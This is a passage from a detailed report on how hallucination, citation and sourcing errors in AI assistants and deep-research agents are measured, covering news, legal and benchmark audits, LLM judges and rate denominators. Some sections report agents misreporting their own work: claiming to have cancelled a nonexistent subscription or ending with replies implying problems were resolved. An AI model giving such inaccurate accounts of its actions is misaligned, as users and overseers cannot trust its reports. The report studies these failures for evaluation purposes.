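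Overconfidence is a problem because readers use tone to decide what to check. One participant found the writing convincing until they looked at the source. DeepTRACE's measure only identifies one-sided answers that sound very sure. It doesn't measure calibration, which would require knowing how often confident answers are right. The judge's instructions reserve the top score for language that is "very clear and confident", so an answer might score higher just for being well written.

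The deep-research agents sounded less certain than most of the answer engines, but their answers were not reliably more balanced. Copilot Think Deeper is the extreme case, with 94.8% of its answers one-sided and none overconfident. Cautious wording is an improvement, but readers of a one-sided answer still don't learn the other side's arguments.

### Legal research and misgrounded answers

Lawyers need a correct statement of the law and an authority that supports it. *Hallucination-Free?* (Magesh, Surani and colleagues, 2025) tested whether commercial legal research tools met this need. According to the paper, Casetext had spoken of "eliminating" hallucinations and LexisNexis had guaranteed "hallucination-free" legal citations.

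Researchers compared Lexis+ AI and two Thomson Reuters products, Westlaw AI-Assisted Research and Ask Practical Law AI, with GPT-4. They preregistered the study, recording their plan before collecting the results. Each of the three legal tools hallucinated between 17% and 33% of the time, less often than GPT-4.

An answer counted as hallucinated if it was incorrect or misgrounded. An incorrect answer describes the law wrongly or makes a factual error. A misgrounded answer describes the law correctly but cites a source that doesn't support it. Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) argues that misgrounding may be even more harmful than inventing a case. A lawyer can discover an invented case by trying to look it up, but has to read a real one to discover that it doesn't support the point.

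Under this definition, claims 2 and 4 in the plant answer are hallucinations because they are false, and claim 1 is one because page A doesn't give the opening date. Claim 3 is not a hallucination because it is true and cites nothing. Yu and colleagues' "synthesis hallucination" covers claims 3 and 4 instead, so the two definitions agree only on claim 4.

Combining the two faults in one rate makes sense for a lawyer, who can't rely on either kind of answer. But the combined rate is easy to misreport. The announcement that infoDOCKET (2024) reproduced said that the tools "produced incorrect information more than 17% of the time", although the rate also includes answers that state the law correctly but are misgrounded. The rate is also calculated per answer, so longer answers have more chances to fail. If each answer made 20 claims, and each claim had an independent 2% chance of being wrong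 or misgrounded, about a third of the answers would count as hallucinated.

### The vendors' objections

In May 2024, Thomson Reuters objected, fairly, that the first version of the study tested Ask Practical Law AI but not Westlaw AI-Assisted Research, which the company considered the right tool for such questions. LawNext's *Stanford Will Augment Its Study Finding That AI Legal Research Tools Hallucinate* (2024) also described the comparison with LexisNexis as unfair.

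The researchers responded to the objection by adding the Westlaw product. In the first version, the LexisNexis and Thomson Reuters tools each hallucinated a little over 17% of the time. With Westlaw included, the range became 17% to 33%, so the 33% rate appears to be Westlaw's, the product Thomson Reuters had recommended.

Jeff Pfeifer, one of LexisNexis's chief product officers, said that the researchers hadn't contacted the company and that its own data suggested a much lower rate, according to Law360's *Nearly 1 In 5 Queries Cause Legal AI Tools To Hallucinate*. Without the company's definition of a hallucination, nobody can tell whether the two figures conflict. Lexis+ AI provides linked citations, and if LexisNexis counts a citation as sound when the link leads to a real case, its rate could be close to zero on the same answers. Stanford HAI similarly notes that a citation can be "hallucination-free"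 in the narrow sense that it exists.

These rates are now mainly of historical interest. LLRX's *"Hallucinations" by West & Lexis AI?* (2026) advises reading the study with caution because it appears to have tested older versions of the products. The study's distinction between incorrect and misgrounded answers remains much more useful than its percentages.

### Journalists rate news answers

The third audit is *News Integrity in AI Assistants* (2025), by the BBC and the European Broadcasting Union (EBU), an association of public broadcasters. It followed a smaller BBC study, published in February 2025, that found significant problems in more than half of the answers it checked. For the larger study, 22 broadcasters in 18 countries, working in 14 languages, each put the same 30 questions to the free versions of ChatGPT, Copilot, Gemini and Perplexity in May and June 2025.

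Journalists then rated 2,709 answers, without knowing which assistant had written them, according to DW (2025), Germany's international broadcaster. For each of five criteria, they recorded no issues, some issues or significant issues:

- **Accuracy** covers both the facts and the wording of direct quotes.
- **Sourcing** asks whether the source that the assistant provides supports the claims.
- **Opinion versus fact** asks whether the answer makes clear which is which.
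- **Editorialising** means adding words that imply a view or judgement not found in the cited source.
- **Context** asks whether a non-expert would get a complete picture that doesn't mislead.

The last two describe faults that a claim-by-claim check can miss. An answer might correctly say that the plant employs 640 people and cite page B, but leave out the recent layoffs. Every claim would be true and supported, yet a reader could easily think the plant was doing well. Jordaan (2026), in *Three separate audits, three research teams, one common failure*, reports the same pattern in later audits, where chatbots got facts right but failed on context and judgement in ways that could lend credibility to conspiracy theories.

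In the BBC and EBU study, 45% of answers had at least one significant issue, and 81% had an issue of some kind. Sourcing was the most common significant problem, at 31%, followed by accuracy at 20% and context at 14%. The sourcing figure includes answers that gave no source at all, so it isn't a rate of misattribution.

One product had a large effect on these averages:

| Assistant | Any significant issue | Significant sourcing issue |
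|---|---|---|
| Gemini | 76% | 72% |
| Copilot | 37% | 15% |
| ChatGPT | 36% | 24% |
| Perplexity | 30% | 15% |

Without Gemini, the overall rate would fall from 45% to about 34%, and the sourcing rate from 31% to about 18%. The report concludes that the problems are systemic, and a third of answers is still a lot. But both rates partly reflect how badly the free version of Gemini handled sources in the early summer of 2025.

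The wording of the questions may also have raised the rate of sourcing errors. The broadcasters asked the assistants to use the broadcasters' own material, with instructions such as "Use DW sources where possible". Few ordinary users would write that, and an assistant that couldn't find anything suitable might have credited the broadcaster anyway. However, the instruction also let journalists check answers against reporting they knew well.

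One answer shows how the criteria overlap. Radio France asked Gemini whether Elon Musk had given a Nazi salute. Gemini cited a satirical Radio France segment as if it were news, added words to a quotation from it and linked to a video from *The Telegraph* that contained none of the information. The journalists found problems with sourcing, quotation, context, tone and the separation of opinion from fact. Treating satire as news probably caused several of these problems, so the number of categories isn't a count of Gemini's separate mistakes.

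Readers would also need the log to tell which step failed, because the answer doesn't show it. Gemini may have had the right Radio France page and attached the wrong link, or it may have taken the quotation from another page without ever opening the segment.

### The news toolkit

The BBC and EBU also published a toolkit with a more detailed list of errors for developers to monitor. Its sourcing section uses "hallucinated" narrowly, in a single entry for "hallucinated sources or links". Other entries cover false claims about whether a source is available, unverifiable claims about sources, and crediting syndicated material to the wrong organisation. The legal study instead uses "hallucinated" for the whole group of errors.

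The toolkit has a separate group for operational issues, which includes an overconfident tone and excessive sensitivity to the wording of a question. The latter includes sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they seem to want to hear. These issues closely match DeepTRACE's measures of overconfidence and one-sidedness, although the toolkit's list came from journalists and DeepTRACE's came from users with research training. The toolkit also counts refusing to answer a legitimate news question as an error, but this was rare in the study, with 17 refusals in 3,113 questions.

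When an assistant attributes a false news claim to a broadcaster that never made it, the error can harm the broadcaster as well as the reader. In separate BBC research that the report cites, 42% of UK adults said they would trust the original news source less if an AI summary contained errors.

### How quickly the results go out of date

In the months between the BBC's first study and the joint one, the share of AI answers in the BBC's own sample with a significant issue fell from 51% to 37%. Better products probably explain part of the drop, but the joint report says that the researchers used the free versions "this time", so the two rounds may not have tested the same kind of product.

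Audit results also depend on the questions asked. Excluding sourcing problems, 47% of answers about the death toll from the Myanmar earthquake had a significant issue, compared with 9% of answers about how many countries would host the 2026 World Cup. The death toll was still changing, so the same product could be right one day and wrong the next. Full Fact, a British fact-checking charity, titled the first report from its AI benchmark *Wrong on Sunday, right on Monday*.

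Published figures are often still cited after the products they describe have changed. In July 2026, Advanced Television's *EBU calls for AI governance frameworks that protect public service media* (2026) still cited the 45% and 31% figures, although the answers behind them were more than a year old. According to DW, EBU members want to repeat the research on a rolling basis, which would help keep the figures current.

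Newer tests have used different questions, with mixed results. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the American broadcaster NPR and NewsGuard, which rates news sites. The chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia, and were less likely than search engines to repeat them uncritically. The AI summaries above search results did worse.

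Two days earlier, Full Fact (2026) had reported that several models gave it misinformation about fake content and false claims circulating online. Some of these answers came after Full Fact had published articles on the claims, when a search could in principle have found the correction. The answers alone don't show whether the models failed to find those articles or found them but didn't use them.

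## Tests in which the right answer or the error is known in advance

An audit counts only the errors that its checkers notice, because nobody has a complete list of the errors in a real report. Researchers can avoid this problem by planting the errors themselves, or by asking questions for which they can list every relevant fact, and can then measure the checkers as well as the agents.

### One planted error at a time

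The planted errors in *Time to REFLECT*, by researchers at Yale and IBM, are often tiny, because a language model rewrote only one step or passage of each run or report. In a report on selenium in crops, the model changed "selenate" to "selenite", a different compound, and in another report it swapped two citation numbers. Two annotators (kappa 0.86) confirmed that only the edited version had the intended error, and that the edit hadn't caused another serious one.

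These were the best results among the 14 judges:

| Where the error was | Cases | Best judge | Original scored higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reasoning | 140 | GPT-OSS-120B | 45.7% |
| Tool use | 132 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 54.5% |
| Finished report | 200 | GPT-5.3-Codex | 47.5% |

Ties counted as misses, so a result below 50% doesn't mean that a judge did worse than chance. The judges of reasoning marked a few qualities, such as coherence, from 1 to 5, and two nearly identical runs can easily get the same marks. Qwen3-32B failed all 140 reasoning cases. It almost certainly gave both versions the same score nearly every time, because a judge that guessed would have got some cases right.

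The paper doesn't report how often the judges rated the two versions equal, which makes the best figures hard to interpret. Suppose a judge prefers the original in 46% of cases. If it rates the versions equal in the other 54%, it misses many errors but never prefers the flawed version. If it prefers the flawed version in all of those cases, its scores are useless.

Some ties are also reasonable. One planted error changed "a system … admits" to "admit", and a long report arguably deserves the same mark with or without that slip. The selenium error is different because it makes a claim false. A test that asked judges to list the errors they found would distinguish judges that missed an error from those that noticed it but reasonably considered it too minor to change the mark.

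Even so, the difference in the judges' results between kinds of error is too large to dismiss. GPT-5.4 scored the original higher in 10 of the 11 cases where the agent picked the wrong tool, but in only 20 of the 54 cases with a wrong citation or a claim that no retrieved source supported. Most of the taxonomies in the earlier sections are largely about wrong citations and unsupported claims.

Newer judges aren't always better. GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from 2025, beat GPT-5.4 (37.1%) and Claude Opus 4.7 (19.3%) on reasoning errors. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (2026), which compared judges of different sizes and generations, also concludes that upgrading the model doesn't improve reliability uniformly.

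### Judging one step or passage at a time

The judges did better when they scored a single step or passage instead of the whole run or report. The table shows how often four of them scored the original higher, in per cent:

| Judge | Whole run | One step | Whole report | One passage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 0.7 | 20.0 | 14.5 | 34.0 |
| Qwen3-32B | 0.0 | 21.4 | 39.5 | 45.5 |
| GPT-5.4 | 37.1 | 55.7 | 38.0 | 55.3 |
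| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 24.1 | 55.4 | 32.5 | 56.9 |

This is a large gain, but part of it comes from directing the judge to the step that contains the error. In a real audit, nobody knows which step that is, so the judge would have to score every one. A 60-step run would take 60 calls, each of which could produce a false alarm.

GPT-5.4 and Gemini 3.1 Pro detected a few kinds of error more easily when judging the agent's whole run than when judging one step at a time. One was shallow reflection, where the agent restates its task without noticing what is missing. Another was drift away from the topic. For example, a paragraph about the design of learning software can seem fine until the judge checks it against the question, which was about Ethiopian universities as institutions. Repeated searching, surprisingly, was easier to detect one step at a time, probably because the judge also received all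 the earlier steps and could tell that the agent had already tried the same search.

### Catches and false alarms

A test that reports only the share of planted errors caught gives a perfect score to a judge that calls every run faulty. *Time to REFLECT* guards against this by pairing each flawed version with its original.

*trajectory-judge* (Mohammadi, 2026) shows how misleading that share can be. The test used a simulated customer-support desk, with 100 clean runs and 300 that each contained one planted fault. In 200 of the faulty runs, the agent's final reply was identical to the one in the clean run. For example, the agent might refund the right amount without first checking that the customer was eligible.

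A small open model that read only the customer's request and the final reply flagged 34% to 76% of these faults, depending on the type. It can't have detected any of them, because the text in front of it was the same with or without the fault. It flagged the matching clean runs just as often. Mohammadi therefore subtracts one rate from the other:

Discrimination = share of faulty runs flagged − share of their clean originals flagged

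The result here was zero. When the same model read every step and was told to check each one, it flagged all 200 faults and none of the 100 clean runs. An even smaller model caught 99% of the faults, but it was useless because it flagged 397 of the 400 runs.

In 50 runs, the agent followed the procedure correctly but added an invented promise to its reply, and the step-by-step judge still missed most of these promises. It caught all 8 replies that used one wording of the promise, but only 1 of the 42 that used the other three. One reply said the agent had cancelled a subscription, although no subscription appeared anywhere in the run. The judge went through all six steps, found them correct and passed the run. Checking the agent's process therefore can't replace checking its final claims.

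### Testing the human checkers

Planted errors can test experts too. *DeepFact* asked PhD-level experts to check sentences in reports on their own specialisms, and hid claims with known answers among those sentences. Working alone, the experts judged 60.8% of the hidden claims correctly.

The experts' score is worse than it sounds, because about four in five of the hidden claims contained a planted error. If the scoring only distinguished supported from unsupported claims, an expert who rejected every claim would have scored about 80%. The experts must therefore have accepted many false claims. They may have expected most of the claims to be true, as is usual in such reports. Only 27% of the unaltered test claims were unsupported.

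The experts then reviewed the verdicts and evidence of three automatic checkers, one after another, and their accuracy rose to 90.9%. Seeing the same claims several times may also have helped. In the first round, they corrected none of the claims that both they and the checker had got wrong, so errors shared by the experts and the checker would probably remain after this kind of review.

*DeepFact* also tested automatic checkers on 621 claims, including the hidden ones. Four older programs that compare claims with search snippets got between 52.5% and 58.5% right. Accepting every claim would have scored about 59%. The paper's own checker, which reads whole documents, scored 83.4% with GPT-4.1 and 87.2% with GPT-5. These scores may be somewhat too high, because the experts reviewed the same checker's verdicts while settling the final labels. With GPT-4.1, the checker cost $1.16 per claim,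 or about $350 for a report with 300 claims.

### Accurate answers that leave most things out

Checking claims one by one has another blind spot. An answer can get a perfect score by making very few claims. Suppose a question has ten relevant facts, and each claim in an answer concerns a different one:

| Answer | Supported claims (precision) | Relevant facts covered | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two claims, no errors | 2/2 = 1.00 | 2/10 = 0.20 | 0.33 |
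| Ten claims, one error | 9/10 = 0.90 | 9/10 = 0.90 | 0.90 |

F1 combines the two shares and is low if either of them is low:

F1 = 2 × precision × coverage / (precision + coverage)

The short answer has higher precision, but most readers would prefer the long one. In the plant example, an agent could write only that the plant opened in May 2019 and cite page B. That answer would get a perfect result on every groundedness score in this report, even though the user also asked about the workforce.

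On the open web, nobody can list every relevant fact. Santillana (2026), in *Precision Is Not Faithfulness*, therefore used Formula 1 races, where a program can derive the facts about a pit stop or an overtaking attempt from timing data. Six leading models explained decisions in races, using only the data supplied. These are the results for two of them:

| Language | Model | Precision | Coverage | F1 |
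|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portuguese | Grok 4.3 | 0.89 | 0.46 | 0.61 |
| Portuguese | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.83 |
| English | Grok 4.3 | 0.88 | 0.84 | 0.86 |
| English | Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.90 | 0.73 | 0.81 |

In Portuguese, Grok had the highest precision of the six models and the lowest F1, while Claude had the lowest precision and the highest F1. The paper's abstract gives Grok's coverage as 0.46 without mentioning that this was only in Portuguese. In English, Grok's coverage was 0.84 and it had the best F1. Its last place on F1 in Portuguese also means little, because four other models scored between 0.62 and 0.65. Still, the most precise model did not have the best F1 in any of the three languages tested.

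F1 penalizes a missing fact and a wrong one about equally, which doesn't suit every purpose. Someone looking up a drug dose, for example, might well prefer two correct claims to nine correct claims and one wrong one. Reporting precision and recall separately lets readers decide which matters more to them.

Even with a complete list of facts, a checker can test only the kinds of claim that the list covers. One explanation named Max Verstappen as the teammate who had benefited from a defensive move, and said the move had shifted the title fight. Neither detail was in the data, but the checker had no category for either kind of claim, so it ignored both and gave the explanation a perfect score for precision.

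### What human preferences can validate

For open questions, benchmark designers have to approximate the list of relevant facts. ScholarQA-CS2, a benchmark of computer-science questions, has a language model collect the key points from several reports, so a fact missing from all of them is unlikely to be on the list. Its judge scores reports on relevance, coverage of these points, and two measures of citation. Designers of such benchmarks often defend their scores by showing that people prefer the higher-scoring reports.

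Hwang, Naik and colleagues (2026), in *Deep Research, Shallow Evaluation*, tested how much this comparison can show. They had five experts rank reports by six systems, then compared the experts' rankings with the benchmark's. The correlation was 0.40 for the order of the systems and 0.25 for individual reports, where 1 means the same order and 0 means no relationship. The experts' preferences therefore moderately supported the benchmark's ranking of systems, but gave much less support to its scores for individual reports.

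The experts also disagreed with each other. Two experts gave the same verdict on a pair of reports (first better, second better or tied) 55.0% of the time, and the judge agreed with the experts 51.6% of the time. The judge and the experts agreed on 83.7% of pairs when one system was strong and the other weak, but on 43.4% when the two systems were similar. A benchmark can therefore appear better validated just because its designers compared systems of very different quality.

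Overall preference is an even weaker test of a single measure. When experts chose the report they preferred, their choices matched the judge's coverage scores in 25.0% of pairs, but agreement rose to 58.3% when the same experts rated coverage itself. This comparison used only 60 pairs, but it suggests that the low figure came mostly from asking experts about overall preference instead of coverage.

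The most useful result for citation error rates comes from a smaller follow-up, in which 15 researchers checked 80 claims against the cited evidence. The judge agreed with them 69% of the time on whether the evidence fully supported the claim. In 85% of the disagreements, or about 26% of all claims, the judge accepted a claim that the researcher had rejected. The reverse happened for about 5% of claims, so the judge's rate of unsupported claims would have been about 22 percentage points lower than the researchers'.

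### How a weak judge distorts the counts

A judge's mistakes don't simply cancel out. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give a formula for their effect on the share of right answers. For an error rate, it becomes:

Reported rate = e × h + (1 − e) × f

Here e is the true error rate, h is the share of real errors that the judge flags, and f is the share of sound claims that it flags by mistake. Suppose a judge has h = 60% and f = 10%. If an agent has errors in 5% of its claims, the measured error rate will be 12.5%. If another agent has errors in 10% of its claims, the measured rate will be 15%, which is only slightly higher even though the true rate is twice as high.

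If people label a sample of claims, researchers can estimate h and f and work backwards:

e = (reported rate − f) / (h − f)

This correction works well if the judge is good. With a weak judge, h − f is small, and dividing by it magnifies any mistake in the estimates. Suppose the judge catches only 30% of errors, so the first agent's reported rate is 11%. If the labelled sample puts f at 8% instead of the true 10%, the corrected rate is 13.6%, which is further from the true 5% than the uncorrected 11%. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns about this problem and notes that such corrections can reverse the order of two models.

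In error taxonomies, h also differs between categories, which distorts their relative counts. If an agent makes 40 fabrications and 40 misattributions, and the judge catches 90% of the fabrications and 30% of the misattributions, the counts will be 36 and 12. Fabrication will look three times as common as misattribution, even if the researchers defined both categories well.

LLM judges are probably especially likely to undercount omissions. *Towards Better Aligned LLM Judges for Radiology Report Evaluation* (2026) planted errors in reports on medical scans. The judges found most of the false findings, but undercounted missing findings whenever a report had more than one. On other reports, where experts had marked the errors, most judges counted too many when there were fewer than six and too few when there were more, so their counts understate the difference between good and bad reports.

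A judge can also detect an error but misclassify it. In Mohammadi's test, the step-by-step judge flagged all 50 runs in which the agent had looked up an invented product code, but labelled 35 of them as a wrong choice of tool. A table of its labels would show at most 15 cases of the intended error instead of 50.

OPPO, Yu and colleagues, Zhan and colleagues, and Fei and colleagues all used LLM judges to count errors by category, and none reported how well the judge detected each category. Their largest categories are probably common in real runs, but the order of the smaller ones, and any count near zero, may reflect which errors the judge detects well.

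### Planted and natural errors

Researchers would ideally measure h with planted errors, since they know exactly how many they planted. But a judge may catch natural errors at a different rate.

*Time to REFLECT* checked its error types against natural runs, so the types are realistic. The edits that plant the errors are less realistic because they are small by design. By contrast, one of the natural reports, about Canada's policy on autonomous weapons, broke down into strings of repeated words, which any judge should notice. A planted error also doesn't change the steps that follow it. If a real agent searches for the wrong year, the pages it finds and the report it writes may all be about that year. When an editor changes the year in one search, every later step still has the right year, and a judge might notice the mismatch. Planted errors of this kind therefore can't test whether judges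 recognise an error that has spread to later steps.

Mohammadi compared planted and real errors directly, but on a small sample. The judge with instructions to check each step flagged 44 of 50 planted cases in which the agent stopped too early. When a real model ran the support desk, it stopped too early 13 times, and the judge flagged 6. All seven missed cases ended with a reply that sounded as if the agent had resolved the problem, while none of the planted cases did. Applying the 88% detection rate from the planted cases to those six flags would give an estimate of about seven early stops instead of 13.

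## Published hallucination rates that measure different things

Published hallucination rates would not be comparable even with perfect judges, because they are calculated differently. A summarization leaderboard divides bad summaries by all summaries, a quiz benchmark divides wrong answers by the questions a model didn't get right, and OpenAI has divided false claims by all claims.

### What the main measures count

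Vectara, which sells software for detecting hallucinations, runs a leaderboard of how often models hallucinate when summarizing. The current version uses about 7,700 articles of up to 32,000 tokens, on subjects including law, medicine and finance. Models have to summarize each article using only what is in it, without inferring anything. A classifier called HHEM then scores each summary from 0 to 1, and a summary that scores below 0.5 counts as a hallucination. Declining to summarize an article lowers a model's separate "answer rate" but doesn't affect its hallucination rate.

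HHEM, the model that scores Vectara's leaderboard, compares each summary only with its source article. A summary should therefore fail if it adds a true fact that isn't in the article, and pass if it repeats the article's mistake. Yet Vectara introduces the leaderboard as a way to find out how often models "generate factually incorrect information".

Google's FACTS Grounding leaderboard also compares responses with a supplied document, but it reports successes instead of errors. A response gets credit only if it adequately answers a request about the document and the document supports every claim in it, so a refusal lowers the score. Google's wider FACTS suite also tests memory, web search and images, so a "FACTS score" is ambiguous unless the test is named.

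AA-Omniscience tests what models remember. Jackson, Keating and colleagues (2025) introduced it in *AA-Omniscience*, with 6,000 questions on 42 topics. Artificial Analysis' *AA-Omniscience v1.1* describes the current version. It has a net score, which rewards right answers and penalizes wrong ones, and a separate hallucination rate. The hallucination rate is the share of wrong answers among all the questions the model didn't answer correctly, including those it declined.

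In 2025, OpenAI reported hallucination rates for GPT-5 on prompts from two public test sets, LongFact and FActScore, which ask for long factual answers. A language model with web access checked the claims in each answer.

| Measure | Task | Evidence set | Unit | "I don't know" | Formula |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vectara hallucination rate | Summarize an article | The article | Summary | Left out | Summaries scoring below 0.5 / summaries written |
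| FACTS Grounding score | Answer a request about a long document | The document | Response | Counts as a failure | Adequate, fully supported responses / all responses |
| AA-Omniscience hallucination rate | Answer questions from memory | Reference answers | Answer | Lowers the rate | Wrong / (wrong + partly right + declined) |
| AA-Omniscience net score | Same | Same | Answer | No penalty | % right − % wrong |
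| OpenAI rate for GPT-5 | Write a long factual answer | The web | Claim | Adds few or no claims | False claims / all claims |

### Three denominators

Suppose a model gets 100 questions. It answers 60 correctly and 10 wrongly, and declines the other 30. Its ten wrong answers can produce three different rates:

Share of all questions = 10 / 100 = 10%

Share of answers given = 10 / (60 + 10) ≈ 14%

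Share of questions not answered correctly = 10 / (10 + 30) = 25%

A user can use the first rate to estimate how often a question will lead to a wrong answer, and the second to estimate how likely an answer they already have is to be wrong. The third, which AA-Omniscience uses, measures how often the model gives a wrong answer when it doesn't have the right one.

The third rate can get worse when a model improves. If the model learns the answers to 20 of the questions it used to decline, it will have 80 right, 10 wrong and 10 declined. It makes no more mistakes than before, but its AA-Omniscience hallucination rate rises from 25% to 50%.

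Real results show how much this matters. Munin is an open-source assistant that answers questions from a research group's own collection of papers. Fischer, Meiler and Elgeti (2026), in *MuninAI*, tested it with several models on 199 multiple-choice biology questions. For two of the models, the published figures work out as follows:

| | Qwen3.8-27B | gpt-oss-20b |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 174 | 112 |
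| Wrong | 10 | 13 |
| Declined or no usable answer | 15 | 74 |
| Wrong / all questions | 5.0% | 6.5% |
| Wrong / answers given | 5.4% | 10.4% |
| Wrong / questions not answered correctly | 40.0% | 14.9% |

Qwen looks better by the first two rates and much worse by the third. The difference between 10 and 13 wrong answers could easily be chance, but Qwen also got 62 more questions right. Most people would choose Qwen, although its hallucination rate by the AA-Omniscience formula is more than twice as high.

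The formula can also give low rates to models with very little knowledge. A program that replied "I don't know" to every question would score 0%. LFM3-1.7B, a very small model, has the third-lowest rate on the current AA-Omniscience list, at 8%. Another very small model, MiniCPM5-1B, had the lowest rate, at 1%, in an earlier version of the list from Artificial Analysis.

The net score guards against this, because the same program would get 0 on a scale from −100 to 100. Artificial Analysis (2025) designed it to reduce the incentive to guess that Kalai and colleagues describe. It is equivalent to Kalai and colleagues' scoring rule with a 50% confidence threshold, which may be too low for medical questions and too high for casual trivia.

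### How much should a refusal cost?

Leaving refusals out can hide most of the difference between two systems. *The Coverage Illusion* (Hussain and Nielbo, 2026) studied a question-answering system for the Danish National Encyclopedia. The system declines to answer if its search finds no documents. The paper compared several search methods on 1,000 real queries, with a language model scoring the answers from 1 to 5 for faithfulness and relevance.

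The simplest method searches for articles similar to the query. Another method, HyDE, has a language model write a hypothetical answer and then searches for articles similar to that answer.

| | Simple search | HyDE | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Queries with sources found | 62.6% | 86.4% | 23.8 points |
| Average score, answered queries only | 4.29 | 4.41 | 0.12 |
| Average score, unanswered queries count as 1 | 3.06 | 3.94 | 0.89 |

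HyDE's advantage is small if unanswered queries are excluded and more than seven times as large if they get the same score as the worst possible answer. Both averages are valid. The first measures the quality of the answers people received, and the second also penalizes the system for not answering. But scoring an honest refusal that low is a strong assumption, and it wouldn't suit a system where a wrong answer could hurt someone.

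Researchers who count claims also have to decide how to calculate an average rate. Suppose one answer makes 2 claims and another makes 18, and each has one unsupported claim. Pooling the claims gives 2/20, or 10%. Averaging the two answers' rates gives (50% + 5.6%) / 2, or about 28%. Fischer and colleagues average by answer so that short and long answers have equal weight. This is reasonable, but it means their figures can't be compared with pooled rates.

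### Two models, several rates

Claude Fable 5.2 currently has the highest net score on AA-Omniscience. At its maximum setting, Artificial Analysis lists an accuracy of 79% and a net score of 67. Since the net score is the percentage right minus the percentage wrong, Fable must have answered about 12% of the questions wrongly. If we ignore partly right answers, which the list doesn't show separately, its three rates are:

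| Denominator | Claude Fable 5.2 |
|---|---|
| All questions | 12% |
| Answers given | 12 / 91 ≈ 13% |
| Questions not answered correctly | 12 / 21 ≈ 57% |

The 57% could be anywhere between about 51% and 63%, because the published scores are rounded. About one in eight of the top model's answers is wrong, on questions chosen to be difficult, but someone who reads that it "hallucinates 57% of the time" will probably think that more than half are.

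Gemini 4 Carbon, at its medium setting, has the lowest hallucination rate, at 4%, which is about one-fourteenth of Fable's. But Gemini isn't among the top three on net score, so its net score is at most 64. With a 4% hallucination rate, that means it answered at most about 66% of the questions correctly. Out of 100 questions, Fable would get about 79 right and 12 wrong, while Gemini would get at most about 66 right and fewer than 5 wrong. A user may prefer Fable if they can check the answers and Gemini if they can't.

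GPT-5 is an older model, but it has rates on measures that differ in more than the denominator:

| Measure | Rate for GPT-5 |
|---|---|
| FActScore prompts, no web access | 3.7% of claims |
| FActScore prompts, web access | 1.0% of claims |
| Vectara leaderboard | More than 10% of summaries |

The first two rates, for the thinking version of GPT-5, are comparable because OpenAI used the same prompts and unit for both. Web access therefore probably explains most of the drop between them.

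The gap between 1.0% and more than 10% has several possible explanations. One is the unit of measurement, because a rate per answer rises with the number of claims in each answer, as it did for the legal research tools. With 12 claims per answer, a 1% error rate per claim would put a false claim in about 11% of answers. HHEM scores whole summaries, so this isn't an exact conversion, but the unit alone could produce a gap this large.

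Another explanation is that a true statement missing from the article counts against GPT-5 on the leaderboard but not in the web check. The instruction not to infer may also put models trained to reason at a disadvantage. When the current leaderboard launched, Vectara noted that several reasoning models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Grok 4, had rates above 10%. Gemini 3 Pro, then new, had a rate of 13.6%, while the much smaller Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite had the lowest rate, at 3.3%.

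Flash-Lite may have a lower hallucination rate than Gemini 3 Pro because it sticks more closely to an article's wording, which is an advantage in a summarizer, or because its summaries say less and so have fewer chances to be wrong. The rate doesn't measure coverage, so it can't show which explanation is right. It also doesn't establish that Flash-Lite is more truthful than Gemini 3 Pro.

### When the log leaves out the evidence

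A clearly defined measure can still fail if the checker doesn't receive the evidence the definition requires, as Fischer and colleagues found in their own tests of Munin.

They tested whether Munin's answers had more support than those of a simpler system, which gives the model the five best-matching documents and prompts it for an answer. They measured faithfulness much as Ragas does, using a small classifier, MiniCheck, to compare each claim with the retrieved passages.

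In the first round, Munin scored only 0.010 to 0.023 higher than the other system across two models and three runs. Most researchers would probably have concluded from such consistent results that Munin didn't improve faithfulness.

The cause was an outdated list of tools. The program that collected the evidence used this list to decide which tool outputs to save, but Munin had since gained two new stages, one for searching the collection and one for reading papers. Their passages never reached MiniCheck, so it marked claims as unsupported even when Munin had read the supporting text. After correcting the list and running the same questions again, they got these results:

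| Model | Simple system | Munin | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 0.290 | 0.627 | +0.336 |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 0.282 | 0.540 | +0.258 |

The answers may have differed because they ran the questions again. But Munin's accuracy changed very little when they repeated other runs, so the missing passages are by far the most likely explanation. The failed comparison also shows that repetition isn't enough, since all three runs used the same faulty list and so had the same error.

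The corrected figures have problems too. Munin retrieved 26 to 38 passages per question, compared with five for the simple system. Fischer and colleagues say that this doesn't inflate the comparison because each system is checked against its own passages. But more passages also give the classifier more chances to accept an unsupported claim. If it had a 1% chance of wrongly matching such a claim to any given passage, it would accept about 5% of them with five passages and 26% with 30. Checking the claims against 30 unrelated passages would show how large this effect is. The effect is unlikely to explain the whole difference, because Munin was also far more accurate.

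The scores can also be too low. Fischer and colleagues say MiniCheck looks for support in one passage at a time, so a claim that combines two papers gets no credit. They therefore treat the scores as minimums, and suggest that most of the remaining unsupported claims combine several passages and aren't hallucinations. Their evidence is that Munin invented no citations to local papers in a separate test. But a system can cite only real papers and still make unsupported claims about them, so someone would need to read a sample of the remaining claims to check whether most of them do combine several passages.

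Faithfulness also cannot be measured when there is no evidence set. Without tools, the same models answered 34% to 39% of the questions correctly, but there were no retrieved passages to compare their answers with. Scoring those answers as 0% faithful would wrongly imply that they had been checked against evidence and found unsupported.

### Near-zero agreement on good answers

To test their judge against people, Hussain and Nielbo had three annotators rate 100 answers from the encyclopedia system for faithfulness on a scale from 1 to 5. The average rating was 4.78, but Krippendorff's alpha, which measures agreement between raters, was only 0.01, about the level expected by chance.

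Alpha has the same weakness as kappa. When nearly every rating is the same, a few differences are enough to bring it down to zero. Suppose two people rate 100 answers. Each gives 95 answers a 5 and the other five a 4, but no answer gets a 4 from both. They agree on 90% of the answers, yet alpha is about −0.05.

Hussain and Nielbo attribute their low alpha to this ceiling and not to genuine disagreement. They are partly right, since the low alpha doesn't mean that the annotators had wildly different views of the answers. But they wrongly claim that even perfectly consistent annotators would get an alpha near zero if almost all ratings were the same. If the two people in the example had given 4s to the same five answers, alpha would be 1.

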